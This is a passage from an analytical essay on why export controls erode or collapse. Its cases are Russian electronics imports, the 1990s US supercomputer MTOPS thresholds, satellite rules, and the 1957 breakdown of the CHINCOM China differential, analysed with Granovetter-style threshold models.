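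Emlinger and Lefebvre argue that sanctions by only some countries cannot reasonably aim to stop imports, except for a few especially sensitive products, and that the realistic goal is to raise the target's costs. This seems right for ordinary goods. But weapons electronics are among the exceptions, and the coalition imposed these controls to limit what Russia could build, so their effect on quantity matters more than their effect on price.

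Figures for 2025 and 2026 are incomplete. The series on Chinese prices ends in August 2025, and trade data for the last two months of that year were only partial. The Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine's *Illusion of Stability* (2026) reports that Russia's "parallel imports", branded goods brought in without the brand owner's consent, fell by 45 percent to $20.9 billion in January to November 2025. Ukraine is a party to the war, and parallel imports include many consumer goods. Russia also caused some of the disruption itself. According to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Parallel Imports of Western Goods Fall Nearly 50% in 2025* (2026), Russian customs tightened checks on goods coming through Kazakhstan late in the year, and importers and logistics firms estimated that up to 10 percent of Russia's imports were stuck at the border by November. Chinese customs data cited by BOFIT (2026) show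 that China's exports of all goods to Russia rose by more than 20 percent to $61 billion in the first half of 2026, but how much of that was controlled electronics is unknown.

### Third states that keep trading

In *Busted Sanctions* (2015), the political scientist Bryan Early distinguished trade-based sanctions-busting, in which firms in third states sell to the target for profit, from aid-based sanctions-busting, in which a third state's government supports the target for political reasons and bears the cost. The profit-seeking firms often operate from countries allied with the state that imposed the sanctions, because such countries tend to have strong commercial ties and their governments have some protection against punishment by an ally. Aid can change more abruptly than trade because it depends on one government's decision, whereas trade is spread across many firms. Cuba lost its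 aid in this way when Soviet support ended.

Firm-level evidence from the Russian case fits the commercial explanation. *To Comply or Not to Comply* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) examined shipping records from major neutral countries. Firms operating there but headquartered in sanctioning states cut their sales of sanctioned products to Russia, while domestic firms increased theirs. Firms that sold more to the sanctioning countries complied more, presumably because they had more to lose.

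A state that imposes a restriction sometimes ends up buying the restricted goods itself. In March 2017 Ukraine blockaded the Donbas, a region partly outside its control that produced anthracite, a type of coal that Ukrainian power stations needed. *The Undoing of Economic Sanctions* compares Russian and Ukrainian trade statistics from before and after the blockade. Russia began to record large anthracite imports from Ukraine that Ukraine did not record as exports, while Ukraine's anthracite imports from Russia rose sharply from almost nothing. Some of the blockaded coal had apparently returned to Ukraine through Russia. A Cato Institute research brief attributes this to Ukraine's dependence on the coal and its difficulty in finding other suppliers.

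### Can circumvention alone cause a collapse?

The recovery of Russia's imports in late 2022 is close to a case of abrupt collapse. According to customs figures, the controls cut imports of battlefield goods by almost half from March to July and had no visible effect from August to December. A Ukrainian air-defence planner who had counted on fewer missiles would have had little time to adjust.

But a country at war wants more electronics than before. If Russia's purchases would have risen by half without the controls, to $1.56 billion a month, the controls blocked 64 percent of them up to July and 33 percent from August. They therefore lost slightly less than half of their effect, which is a serious setback but not quite a collapse by the definition used here. With a smaller rise in demand, it would count as a collapse, so the classification depends on how much Russia would have bought without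 the controls, which nobody observed.

Circumvention explains only part of the recovery in Russia's imports. Chinese companies produced 41 percent of the battlefield goods Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023, and many of those sales may have reflected foreign availability.

Circumvention usually weakens a control gradually because each route carries a limited share of the trade. Even at its peak, the Indian route supplied goods worth only about an eighth of Russia's pre-war monthly imports of battlefield goods. A control can fail faster if a large neighbour with an existing trade network starts selling soon after the control begins, as China did. It can also fail quickly if a single threat holds back many routes and is then withdrawn. Indian sales fell by about 95 percent in a month, apparently in part because banks feared American penalties. If Washington withdrew that threat,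 traders in several countries could resume sales at once, though the cause would be a government's decision rather than the smugglers' skill.

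## Technical progress and foreign supply

A control can lose its effect even if every exporter obeys it. Products that never needed a licence may become good enough to replace the restricted ones, or a supplier the control doesn't cover may start selling a comparable product. Stricter enforcement would not help in either case, because nobody is breaking a rule.

Suppose a government requires a licence for computers that score above 100 on some measure, and the best computer sold without one scores 25. If ordinary computers double in speed every two years, they reach 100 in four. If the government then leaves the threshold alone, officials must license machines that thousands of shops sell. If it raises the threshold, the target may lawfully buy machines it couldn't buy before. The target's computers improve either way. A government that keeps raising its threshold can keep the target's computers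 behind the best ones, but it can't hold them below a fixed level of performance.

### The supercomputer thresholds

This happened to US controls on supercomputers in the 1990s. Officials rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from a machine's design. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, put the 1992 licensing threshold at 195 MTOPS. Only a few supercomputers existed then, and American firms had made almost all of them. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) raised the threshold to 1,500 MTOPS in a 1994 rule, *Computers*.

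In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Sales to Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licence, while a near-total ban covered Iran, North Korea and the others in tier 4. Most of the argument was about tier 3, whose 50 members included China, Russia, India and Israel.

| Date | Tier 3 sales needed a licence above (MTOPS) | Rise in the civilian level |
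|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 for military buyers, 7,000 for civilian buyers | |
| July 1999 | 6,500 for military buyers, 12,300 for civilian buyers | 1.8 times |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | 1.6 times |
| August 2000 | 28,000 for all buyers | 1.4 times |
| January 2001 | 85,000 for all buyers | 3.0 times |
| January 2002 | 190,000 for all buyers | 2.2 times |

The dates from 1999 on are when presidents announced the changes, some of which took effect months later. Officials gave much the same reason each time. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000), which wrote the August 2000 level into the regulations, cites "continuing technological advancement in the computer industry".

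The civilian threshold rose 27-fold in six years, but the performance of ordinary computers rose by roughly as much. *Export Controls* (1998), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, gives a rating of 408 MTOPS for a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip. At the time, a civilian buyer in China could get a machine about 17 times as powerful without a licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 most new desktops rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, so the unlicensed limit was 16 to 32 times as high as a desktop's rating. Relative to ordinary desktops, the control had loosened only a little, if at all.

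The computing power needed for the tasks that worried the Pentagon didn't grow in the same way. American engineers had designed the F-22 fighter on a 958-MTOPS Cray. *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, a 1998 study for the Defense and Commerce Departments, identified 172 military applications that ran on machines of up to 28,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000). GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Defense Department's computing needs. These figures overstate how much the hardware helps a buyer, since a program that ran on a fast machine may not have needed it, and a nuclear simulation also needs data from real tests. Even so, by 2002 a government that wanted to prevent foreign buyers from running particular calculations had given up nearly all of its control.

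### The Stanford study

Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) made the main argument for the 1996 thresholds in *Building on the Basics*, a Stanford study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. They reasoned that a useful threshold has to lie between two bounds. The lower bound is the performance that governments can no longer keep from spreading, and the upper bound is the performance at which important military uses begin. If the lower bound rises above the upper one, no threshold can be useful.

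The lower bound depends on how computers reach their users. A manufacturer can keep track of a few hundred large machines that it installs and services itself, but not thousands of small ones that resellers sell and owners can upgrade without help. Goodman and colleagues also allowed up to two years for a new product's market to mature. GAO explains that the first buyers replace their machines after about that long, and the manufacturer may not know where the old ones go.

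They put the lower bound for a control threshold at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995 and expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. They also found a group of military research applications that began at roughly 7,000 MTOPS and a group of operational ones, such as defence against anti-ship missiles, at 10,000. This left a narrow range for a threshold, which the rising lower bound would soon eliminate. They concluded that controls below about 7,000 MTOPS would soon become too burdensome for government and industry, grow less effective, and damage the credibility of export controls in general.

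This forecast was accurate. By autumn 2000 the computer industry expected to sell a four-processor machine with about 24,000 MTOPS, and the government had raised the civilian level to 20,000 that February.

The study's argument had gaps, which GAO examined in detail. Goodman and colleagues' case rested on enforcement being too expensive, but they did not estimate its cost. Their tests were also vague. They said tracking becomes difficult at anywhere from 200 to several thousand units. The departments had asked them to assess what countries such as China could do with the machines, but they did not, because the government had no systematic data. Officials followed the study only in part. They set the level for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, well within the range the study had called uncontrollable, and could not tell GAO why.

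Exports grew quickly under the new rules. Sales of high-performance computers to tier 3 countries rose from 25 in fiscal year 1995 to 171 in fiscal year 1997, while licence approvals for all destinations fell from 395 to 42. But the government had rarely refused licences before the change. In fiscal year 1995 it denied only one application, although exporters withdrew dozens of others and may have decided against filing more.

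### Were foreign suppliers the problem?

American law has defined foreign availability since the Export Administration Act of 1979. Goods meet the definition if the target can get them from outside the United States without restriction, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that the control can't achieve its purpose. A foreign product doesn't count if its own government restricts its export.

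On that definition, GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a companion to the report on the Stanford study, found no foreign availability above 2,000 MTOPS for tier 3 countries. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad, and they were subject to American rules. Three Japanese firms competed worldwide, but two had sold nothing to tier 3 countries and the third didn't break down its sales by country. A German firm had made a few sales there, and a British firm had never sold a system outside the European Union. Japan and Germany had their own controls at the same level.

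The target countries' own machines were few and weak. China's Galaxy and Dawning computers were thought to reach about 2,500 MTOPS, though China claimed 13,000 for the newest Galaxy. A US Energy Department official believed Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS.

The most persuasive evidence came from the American exporters, who told GAO that they had lost no tier 3 sales to foreign competitors. They said this even though they wanted looser rules and had a strong incentive to complain of lost orders.

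The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was a "Cold War concept" that made little sense in global markets. It preferred to speak of worldwide availability, which includes American products. Much of the disagreement came from this difference in terms. GAO was looking for foreign manufacturers who could replace American ones, while Goodman and colleagues were describing American machines that had already spread beyond anyone's control, so both could be right. In 1998, for example, an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking export law after 17 computers went to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, with no foreign manufacturer involved.

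The two problems need different remedies. If foreign manufacturers are the problem, a government needs to recruit their governments into a supplier coalition. If its own industry's products are the problem, it needs to monitor resellers and second-hand buyers, or stop controlling the products it can't track. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency pointed out that the two problems can also make each other worse, because American sales of computers and parts help to create foreign availability. China based its Galaxy and Dawning machines on American technology, and India built its Param series around American processors.

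### Linked machines and a new measure

By the end of the 1990s a buyer could avoid the threshold by linking many small computers into a cluster. In December 2000 GAO reported that engineers had reached about 70,000 MTOPS with readily available components, while exports to tier 3 countries needed a licence from 28,000. The fastest mass-market processors in the summer of 2000 rated between 3,000 and 4,000, so fewer than 25 would reach 70,000, before any loss from linking them. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India knew how to build such systems.

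They also said that a cluster is harder to run than to build. Someone has to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move data among the machines, and without a vendor's software much of this is manual work. In October 2001 the Defense Department concluded in an analysis that a cluster did not match a single high-performance computer. The State Department disagreed, saying that clusters had made the whole control unworkable.

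In 2000 GAO called the control ineffective because countries of concern could build clusters, but in 2002 it objected to a higher threshold because those countries could then buy machines that they had "had difficulty constructing on their own". The two findings are compatible if a cluster is a partial substitute for such a machine. In that case, the control no longer kept those countries from getting computing power of this order, but it still made them spend more labour on less reliable systems, and the new threshold removed that burden.

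The 2002 increase also came before the market required it. President Bush's report to Congress relied on a prediction that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which come close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early that year. Officials had taken the prediction from industry without making a formal study. When GAO contacted the ten companies that the report listed as makers, only Unisys was producing such a server. Some of the others planned to start in 2003 or later, and some had no plans at all. The United States, which had done most to promote these controls, also raised its threshold alone. The other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement still had a threshold of 28,000 MTOPS, so for a while the United States was a source of foreign availability for them, because American firms could sell computers without a licence that their Japanese and German competitors could not.

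By then few people defended MTOPS. It counted the many simple operations that cheap chips perform for video and sound, and so could overstate their scientific power by up to a factor of two. It also understated vector computers, which apply one instruction to many numbers at once and mattered more for weapons work. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members agreed to replace it with Adjusted Peak Performance, measured in weighted teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion calculations a second). According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the new formula counts only high-precision calculations and multiplies their rate by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. At the new threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops, a vector machine needs a licence above about 0.83 trillion calculations a second, and an ordinary machine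 above 2.5 trillion.

The new formula better targeted specialised machines that few companies made, but the threshold still became outdated. The Bureau of Industry and Security had chosen 0.75 partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary parts were already on the list of the world's 500 fastest computers. Four years later, the Wassenaar members agreed to raise the threshold, according to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*.

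### How long a fixed threshold lasts

Let P be the performance of the best uncontrolled product today, C the threshold, and D the time in which uncontrolled products double in performance. After a time t, the best uncontrolled product performs at P × 2^(t/D). It reaches the threshold when

P × 2^(t/D) = C

Dividing by P and taking logarithms to base 2 gives the life of the threshold:

t = D × log2(C / P)

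A control threshold's life is the number of times the performance of the best uncontrolled product must double to reach it, multiplied by the time each doubling takes. A threshold at four times that product's performance lasts two doubling times, and one at eight times lasts three.

The MTOPS figures give two estimates of the doubling time. Desktops rose from 408 in 1998 to between 6,000 and 12,000 in 2004, roughly four to five doublings in six years, or one every 15 to 19 months. Goodman and colleagues forecast that the lower bound of control would rise from about 4,500 in mid-1995 to 16,000 at the end of 1999, which implies a doubling about every 30 months. The table uses 18 and 30 months, and counts the life from the date of the uncontrolled product.

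| Threshold | Best uncontrolled product | Doublings | Life at 18 months | Life at 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 (January 1996) | 4,500 in mid-1995 | 0.64 | 11 months | 19 months |
| 28,000 (August 2000) | 26,000 in early 2001 | 0.11 | 2 months | 3 months |
| 85,000 (January 2001) | 26,000 in early 2001 | 1.71 | 31 months | 51 months |
| 190,000 (January 2002) | 26,000 in early 2001 | 2.87 | 52 months | 86 months |

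The 7,000 threshold was out of date by early 1997 even at the slower rate, but it stayed in force until July 1999. Officials set the 28,000 level just above the performance of an eight-processor machine they expected in early 2001, and President Clinton replaced it that January. The 85,000 level should have lasted until at least autumn 2003 but was replaced after a year, which is consistent with GAO's finding that the 2002 increase was premature.

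A threshold's useful life grows only with the logarithm of its level, so a generous threshold adds less time than one might expect. Doubling the threshold adds one doubling time, whatever its starting level. With an 18-month doubling time, a tenfold increase adds about five years.

Legal delays use up some of that time. After 1998, exporters had to notify the government before selling machines above a certain performance level to tier 3, and an increase in that level took effect only six months after the president justified it to Congress. Ordinary computers improve by about 26 percent in six months at the faster rate, so a level set 26 percent above what they can do at the time of the justification is out of date on the day it takes effect. Goodman and colleagues had recommended a review at least every twelve months.

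The formula works badly when performance jumps. A manufacturer who puts 32 processors in a machine instead of eight gains up to two doublings at once. The formula works even worse for clusters, because the buyer decides how many machines to link. If P is the 70,000 MTOPS of the best clusters in 1999, the ratio for the 28,000 threshold is below one and its life is negative, so the threshold had already expired when it was set. The formula also assumes that the target's task stays the same size. If better methods shrink the task, as with the falling cost of training AI models, the threshold expires sooner.

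Steady improvement of this kind gradually erodes a control, and those who rely on the control can predict the erosion years ahead, as the Stanford forecast showed. A sudden advance such as clustering may give them much less warning.

### Supply that a control creates

Foreign supply may already exist when a government looks at the market, but a control can also create it, because customers who can't get a product, or who fear losing access to it, will pay someone else to make it.

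Suppose a European company would have to spend $300 million to develop a rival product and would earn $20 million on each sale, after production costs. It needs 15 sales to recover its investment, so it stays out if it expects only ten. If an American control brings it ten more, it goes ahead. Once it has spent the $300 million, it will keep selling as long as the price covers the cost of production, so lifting the control may not win back the customers American companies lost. Chinese chipmakers have similarly gained customers from American controls.

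American commercial satellites are the usual example. In the 1990s, American manufacturers launched some of their satellites on Chinese rockets. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that two of these manufacturers, Loral and Hughes, faced allegations that they had passed technology to China through these launches, and that the House of Representatives set up a committee to investigate in 1998. Congress then moved commercial communications satellites from the Commerce Department's list to the State Department's munitions list, effective March 1999.

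The munitions rules covered sales to allies as well as rivals. They also had no exemption for small amounts of American content, so a European satellite with a single listed American part needed American permission before it could go to a Chinese launch site. This gave foreign manufacturers a reason to stop using American parts. The French company Alcatel began to offer satellites it advertised as free of American parts, and Chinese rockets launched several from 2005 onward.

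Merton blames these rules for the fall in American market share from 73 percent in 1995 to 25 percent in 2005. At least one competitor, Alcatel, did change its design because of them, but analysts have good reasons to dispute how much of the decline the rules caused.

One is timing, since about 19 of the 48 points would have gone before the rules took effect if the American share had fallen steadily over the decade. Shares in such a small market are also unstable. If customers order 20 satellites in a year, each order accounts for five points, so the choice of 1995 or 2005 as an endpoint could change the result considerably. European manufacturers had been improving anyway, with their governments' support, and the end of the telecommunications boom in 2000 left all manufacturers competing for fewer orders. Two figures ten years apart can't separate these causes. A better test would be whether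 the American share fell further among customers who needed American permission than among those who did not, such as American operators launching at home.

The rules were more successful at their original aim, stopping American companies from helping China's rocket programme. American manufacturers stopped launching from China, although China could still buy satellites in Europe and gain experience by launching them. In 2014, with Congress's permission, the government returned most commercial satellites to the Commerce Department's list but kept the ban on sending them to China. The change mainly eased sales to allies, whose orders American manufacturers had been losing. Later market shares don't show what caused the decline either, because European competitors had already paid for their designs and had no reason to leave the market when the rules changed.

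## Exceptions, allied pressure and the sudden loss of a coalition

Each government in a supplier coalition gives up sales while it applies the common control. When it no longer thinks the control is worth the lost sales, it can ask the others to shorten the list of controlled goods or allow a particular sale, or it can stop applying the control. In a coalition that decides by consensus, as CoCom did, a single member can block a shorter list, but permission for one sale is easier to get. Discontent therefore tends to lead to a growing number of exceptions to a rule that hasn't changed on paper.

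### Where the pressure comes from

In the 1950s exporters, allied governments and China itself pushed for exceptions to the embargo that America's allies applied to China. British exporters did so through trade associations and Parliament. The State Department's *British Considerations of the Reduction of East-West Trade Controls* (1955) records a London meeting at which British officials said they were under pressure from several constituencies, partly because some businesses had missed out on the general prosperity.

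The British government had to choose which requests to support. Steele (1991), in *Anglo-American Tensions Over the Chinese Offshore Islands, 1954-1958*, describes how the Cabinet approved a sale of Land Rovers to China over American objections but reduced the number. Officials turned down diesel engines because China could have fitted them to boats and used the boats to attack islands held by Taiwan.

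China pressured Japan by withholding coal and iron ore, according to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957). China has since restricted mineral exports in response to American controls on chips.

The coalition's leader often has good reason to give way, because an exception does less damage than a public quarrel and goes to the member that is complaining most. In April 1956 President Eisenhower backed a plan to "wink at the exceptions our allies make", hoping they would agree to ban copper sales to the Soviet bloc in return. Such exceptions can hold a coalition together for years, though they also make leaving more tempting for members that are losing orders.

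### Ten suppliers

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) studies choices that depend on what others do, such as whether to join a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before he does, because with fewer, joining would do him more harm than good. (These thresholds are unrelated to the performance thresholds in control lists.) Someone with a threshold of 0 will start a riot alone, while a more cautious person in a crowd of 100 may wait until 80 have joined.

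The same reasoning can apply to suppliers. Suppose ten countries refuse to sell a product to the target. No government wants to face its allies' anger alone, but each departure spreads the blame and makes the control less effective. Governments have different thresholds for leaving because some have more trade at stake or depend less on the coalition's leader.

If the thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the supplier with a threshold of 0 leaves first. Its departure leads the supplier with a threshold of 1 to leave, those two departures lead the supplier with a threshold of 2 to leave, and so on until all ten have left. If the second supplier's threshold is 2 instead of 1, perhaps because the leader has offered it a loan, the first supplier still leaves but no others follow.

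| Round | Total departures, thresholds 0, 1, 2, 3 … 9 | Total departures, thresholds 0, 2, 2, 3 … 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 |

The average threshold is 4.5 in one coalition and 4.6 in the other, so a survey of the ten governments would show almost no difference in their attitudes to the control. This is why Granovetter warned against judging individual attitudes from what a group ends up doing.

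To work out the result for any coalition, let F(n) be the number of suppliers whose threshold is n or less. If n suppliers have left by one round, F(n) will have left by the next:

n(next round) = F(n)

Departures stop when F(n) equals n. With the changed threshold, F(0) and F(1) are both 1, so only one member leaves. For a complete break, F(n) must be greater than n for every n from 0 to one less than the size of the group (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*).

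The model can also explain why a coalition withstands pressure for years and then collapses suddenly. Suppose one supplier starts with a threshold of 3 and the other nine start with 4, and each year of lost orders lowers every threshold by one. Nobody leaves in the first two years. In the third year, the first supplier's threshold reaches 0 and the others' reach 1, so the first leaves and the other nine follow. Annual membership counts would show no decline before then. Exceptions can delay the collapse by making it cheaper to stay, but they can also hasten it if members react to competitors' sales as they would to departures.

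Real governments are less predictable than this. An election or a scandal can make one leave early, or stay when it had planned to go. Macy and Evtushenko allowed for such accidents by giving each member a probability of acting:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L)))

Here T is the member's threshold and L is the share of the group that has already acted, both in percent. A smaller m means more randomness. At the two values of m used most in the study, a supplier one departure short of its threshold in a group of ten would have a 12 or 27 percent chance of leaving in each round. A stalled breakup may therefore resume, though in this version of the model suppliers can also come back. In simulations of larger groups, a little randomness made the outcome less sensitive to any single threshold. The effects of chance grew with the size of the group, so they may be less useful for predicting what a coalition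 of ten or fifteen governments will do.

### Hidden doubts

To forecast with the model, an analyst has to know the thresholds, and governments may hide them. The economist Timur Kuran developed this point to explain why revolutions take people by surprise. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people who dislike their government tend to conceal it while the opposition looks weak, so everyone overestimates the government's support. A small event that makes the opposition look slightly larger persuades some people to speak up, their example persuades others, and a government that seemed secure can fall. In an interview with Persuasion, Kuran recalled that weeks before the Russian revolution of February 1917, Lenin told an audience that he would not live to see it.

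A minister who publicly questions a common control may similarly annoy a powerful ally and gain nothing if the other members stay. But governments in a coalition negotiate constantly, and they have to reveal some of what they want in order to bargain for it. Diplomats should therefore be harder to surprise than the public. The coalition's leader can also hide its preferences by threatening penalties it doesn't intend to impose.

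### The China differential

CoCom's members extended their controls to China in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Chinese troops then entered the war, and in May 1951 the UN General Assembly recommended an embargo on strategic goods. In 1952 CoCom's members set up a separate China Committee (CHINCOM) to apply stricter controls to China. According to Steele, they banned about 207 items for China that they did not control for the Soviet bloc, a gap that became known as the China differential. The United States banned all its trade with China.

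The fighting in Korea ended in 1953. In August 1954 the members shortened the list for the Soviet bloc, which widened the differential even though they added nothing to the Chinese list. According to the CIA, pressure for change had grown since the start of that year, mainly from Britain, Japan, France and West Germany. Those four, along with Norway, Denmark and Portugal, made up seven of the committee's 15 members, and all seven objected on principle to treating China more harshly than the Soviet bloc.

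At the London meeting in September 1955, British officials also argued that China could get the goods through Eastern Europe at negligible extra cost. They thought the controls were "disintegrating in any case" and that it was better to change them in an orderly way. The Americans replied that China evidently hated the differential, so the West should keep it until China offered something in return.

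That winter Britain nearly broke with the coalition. In November ministers decided to give the United States until the new year and then act alone. John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state, warned that this would bring down "the entire cooperative structure", and Charles Wilson, the American defence secretary, threatened consequences for the exchange of security information. Britain agreed to wait for talks in Washington, where the two governments decided to relax the controls gradually.

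American officials then had to decide what they could give up. *Summary Report and Recommendations* (1956), an interagency paper from March of that year, shows that the State and Commerce Departments were ready to relax controls on 73 items, while the Defense Department wanted to offer fewer. Japan had asked for changes to about 130. The officials calculated that abolishing the whole differential would hardly increase the allies' exports, though Japan's might rise by about 3 percent. They attributed the pressure mainly to the allies' domestic politics.

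Congress strongly opposed any concession to China, so the administration relaxed the controls in a way that didn't require a public announcement. In May 1956 Dulles and Selwyn Lloyd, the British foreign secretary, agreed informally that Britain could make wider use of exceptions. For most controlled goods, a CHINCOM member had to consult the others before a sale and show that it was getting something valuable in return. But for some goods banned only for China, a member could sell first and notify the others afterwards. In the second half of the year, members used this easier procedure more than any other.

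Exceptions reached $79 million for 1956. The CIA's figures, in millions of dollars, show how China's recorded imports from non-communist countries changed:

| Source of imports | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHINCOM members | 80 | 110 | 202 |
| Other non-communist countries | 193 | 211 | 206 |
| Total | 273 | 321 | 408 |

If the goods sold under exceptions all arrived within the year, they made up about two-fifths of what China bought from members. Chinese imports of metals and machinery doubled, to about $40 million. Some of this growth may have been existing trade that had previously gone unrecorded. The CIA estimated that unrecorded imports, which it believed came mostly from CHINCOM countries, fell from $76 million to $50 million between 1955 and 1956.

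By September 1956 the Americans were alarmed and proposed limits on exceptions. The British Cabinet agreed not to speed up its use of exceptions. It was planning to intervene at the Suez Canal, and Lloyd had told his colleagues that Britain might need American help to buy oil.

The Soviet invasion of Hungary that autumn made it harder to justify treating the Soviet Union better than China. Britain took this as a reason to shorten the Chinese list, and the United States took it as a reason to lengthen the Soviet one.

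### The break of May 1957

On 7 May 1957 France proposed that CHINCOM eliminate the differential within six months to a year. The same day the United States proposed to free many items but tighten the controls on the rest. Neither plan won the unanimous support it needed. The Americans pressed France so hard that the French ambassador in Washington reportedly nearly offered to resign, and France eventually withdrew its proposal.

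A small group of delegates put forward a compromise on 21 May. The United States and a majority of the members supported it two days later, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it, while Japan and Canada reserved their positions. Britain then suggested quotas, some of them set at zero, which would have let members keep blocking those sales to China without publicly calling it an embargo. The United States didn't accept this.

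Hansard (1957), the official record of British parliamentary debates, shows Lloyd telling the House of Commons on 27 May that the committee was trying again that day to reach agreement. The effort failed, and on 30 May he announced that Britain would use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc. Goods banned for both remained under embargo. Goods that Britain sold freely to the Soviet bloc became available to China at once, on request, but those under Soviet quotas had to wait until the members had agreed on quotas for China.

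When a member of Parliament asked whether the other countries would follow, Lloyd replied that they had not made their attitudes clear, according to Hansard. He thought they had waited to hear from Britain, and he expected most of them to do the same. Time reported soon afterwards that Norway had followed Britain and that others probably would. CoCom survived, and its members merged the two lists in 1958.

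The American reaction was mild compared with the threats of 1955. The State Department expressed regret but emphasised that Britain would keep its other controls. On 5 June Eisenhower said publicly that he saw little merit in the differential. He had privately doubted for at least a year that anyone could hold back such trade permanently. Harold Caccia, the British ambassador in Washington, had predicted little or no hostile reaction. Two weeks before the announcement, Dulles had advised Eisenhower to let Britain and Japan "go it alone". Kuran's argument therefore explains why the public might have been surprised, but senior officials on both sides had expected the break.

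### How much was left to lose

On 17 June the CIA estimated that China would save about $35 million a year if the other CHINCOM members lowered their controls to the level applied to the Soviet bloc, though the body of the memorandum gives this figure as an upper limit. Transport would cost China less because Western ships could carry goods such as crude oil that had previously travelled overland. China would also stop paying extra for secret purchases and for rubber that it had chosen to buy in more expensive markets outside CHINCOM's control.

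The saving was equal to about 9 percent of China's recorded imports from non-communist countries in 1956. The CIA also estimated possible gains from further changes:

| Change | Possible annual gain to China |
|---|---|
| CHINCOM controls fall to the Soviet-bloc level | $35 million |
| Western ships may carry refined oil products to China | $30 million |
| The United States treats China like the rest of the Soviet bloc | $75 million |
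| China drops its own restrictions on trade with Japan | $50 million |

Britain's announcement directly affected only the differential. The American embargo, which by this estimate did more damage, stayed in force. The CIA also thought that looser controls would do little to help China obtain goods it couldn't already get by transshipment. The leakage rate for most goods was probably already high, and the differential worked mainly by making them more expensive.

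The collapse of the differential therefore changed much less than its sudden legal end suggests. Steele concludes that Britain gained little extra trade, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan hadn't expected much. The United States, which relied on the differential most, had known since December 1955 that Britain might leave. That gave American planners a long time, eighteen months, to adjust to losing a control worth $35 million a year, so for them this looks more like erosion than collapse.

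The break may have mattered more than the CIA's figure suggests, for two reasons. First, a total in dollars can hide a shortage of something essential. The American officials who reviewed the lists in 1956 thought China could get nearly everything elsewhere, but picked out 37 items whose control was most likely to hold back its industry. Second, exceptions can be reversed. The American plan of May 1957 would have tightened them, and the controls might have regained some of their effect if the allies had accepted it, but Britain's decision ended that possibility.

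Nobody knows how much of its original effect the differential had lost by 1957, because the CIA's memorandum gives no comparable figure for 1952. But the trade figures show that China's purchases from members had grown two and a half times in two years while the formal rule stayed in place.

### A crowd or a leader?

Macy and Evtushenko point out that Granovetter's paper did not test his model on real events. The China differential seems to fit the model well. At least seven governments disliked the policy for three years without leaving, then one left and others followed. Lloyd believed they had been waiting for Britain, which suggests that several had a threshold of 1.

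The simple model ignores differences between members and counts each departure equally, so Portugal could have started the same chain as Britain. But Washington could have punished Portugal with little harm to itself, whereas it needed Britain in NATO and had just begun to repair relations after Suez. If the others were waiting for proof that a member could leave without serious punishment, Britain's example counted for more than Portugal's would have.

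A modified model can give members different weights. Suppose Britain counts as five suppliers and the other members all have thresholds between one and five. When Britain leaves, the count jumps to five and everyone else leaves in the next round. An ordinary cascade would take more rounds, and some governments would stay after Britain left and change their minds only when smaller members followed. Norway left soon after Britain in 1957, which either version can explain. To tell them apart, a historian would need to find a government that was still undecided in June and left because Norway did.

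The members' shared grievances could also explain much of what happened. Peace in Korea and the shorter Soviet list had given them all the same reason to leave, so some might have left that year whatever Britain did. But the members had waited three years and then moved when Britain did, so Britain's decision probably influenced at least the timing.

Thresholds can also change quickly. In November 1955 Britain was ready to leave the coalition on its own. A few weeks later it had changed its mind because of American threats, but by May 1957 it was ready again. To forecast the break, an analyst would have needed to know both how many allies were unhappy and how far the United States would actually go to punish an ally.

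### Napoleon's blockade and the Siberian pipeline

The Continental System was Napoleon's attempt to defeat Britain by closing Europe to its trade. He began it in November 1806, and Russia joined in 1807. Smuggling was widespread from the start, and Napoleon himself undermined the system by issuing licences that let French merchants trade with Britain. In 1810 he expanded the licences and admitted colonial goods at very high duties, while still expecting his allies to obey the original ban. Russian landowners and merchants, who had lost Britain as their best customer for timber, hemp and grain, received no comparable relief.

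In December 1810 Tsar Alexander I opened Russian ports to neutral ships, which often carried British or colonial goods, and put heavy duties on French luxuries. He was also quarrelling with Napoleon over Poland and the German duchy of Oldenburg, so trade was only part of his reason for doing this. Other countries did not quickly follow. Sweden made peace with Britain in July 1812, and Prussia changed sides in early 1813, after Napoleon had invaded Russia and lost most of his army there.

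Russia's break with the Continental System helped bring it down, mainly by leading to a war that destroyed Napoleon's power to enforce it. Most of the other members had stayed because they feared the French army, so the number of departures does not explain the collapse well. A powerful member's defection can therefore lead others to leave even if they are not imitating it.

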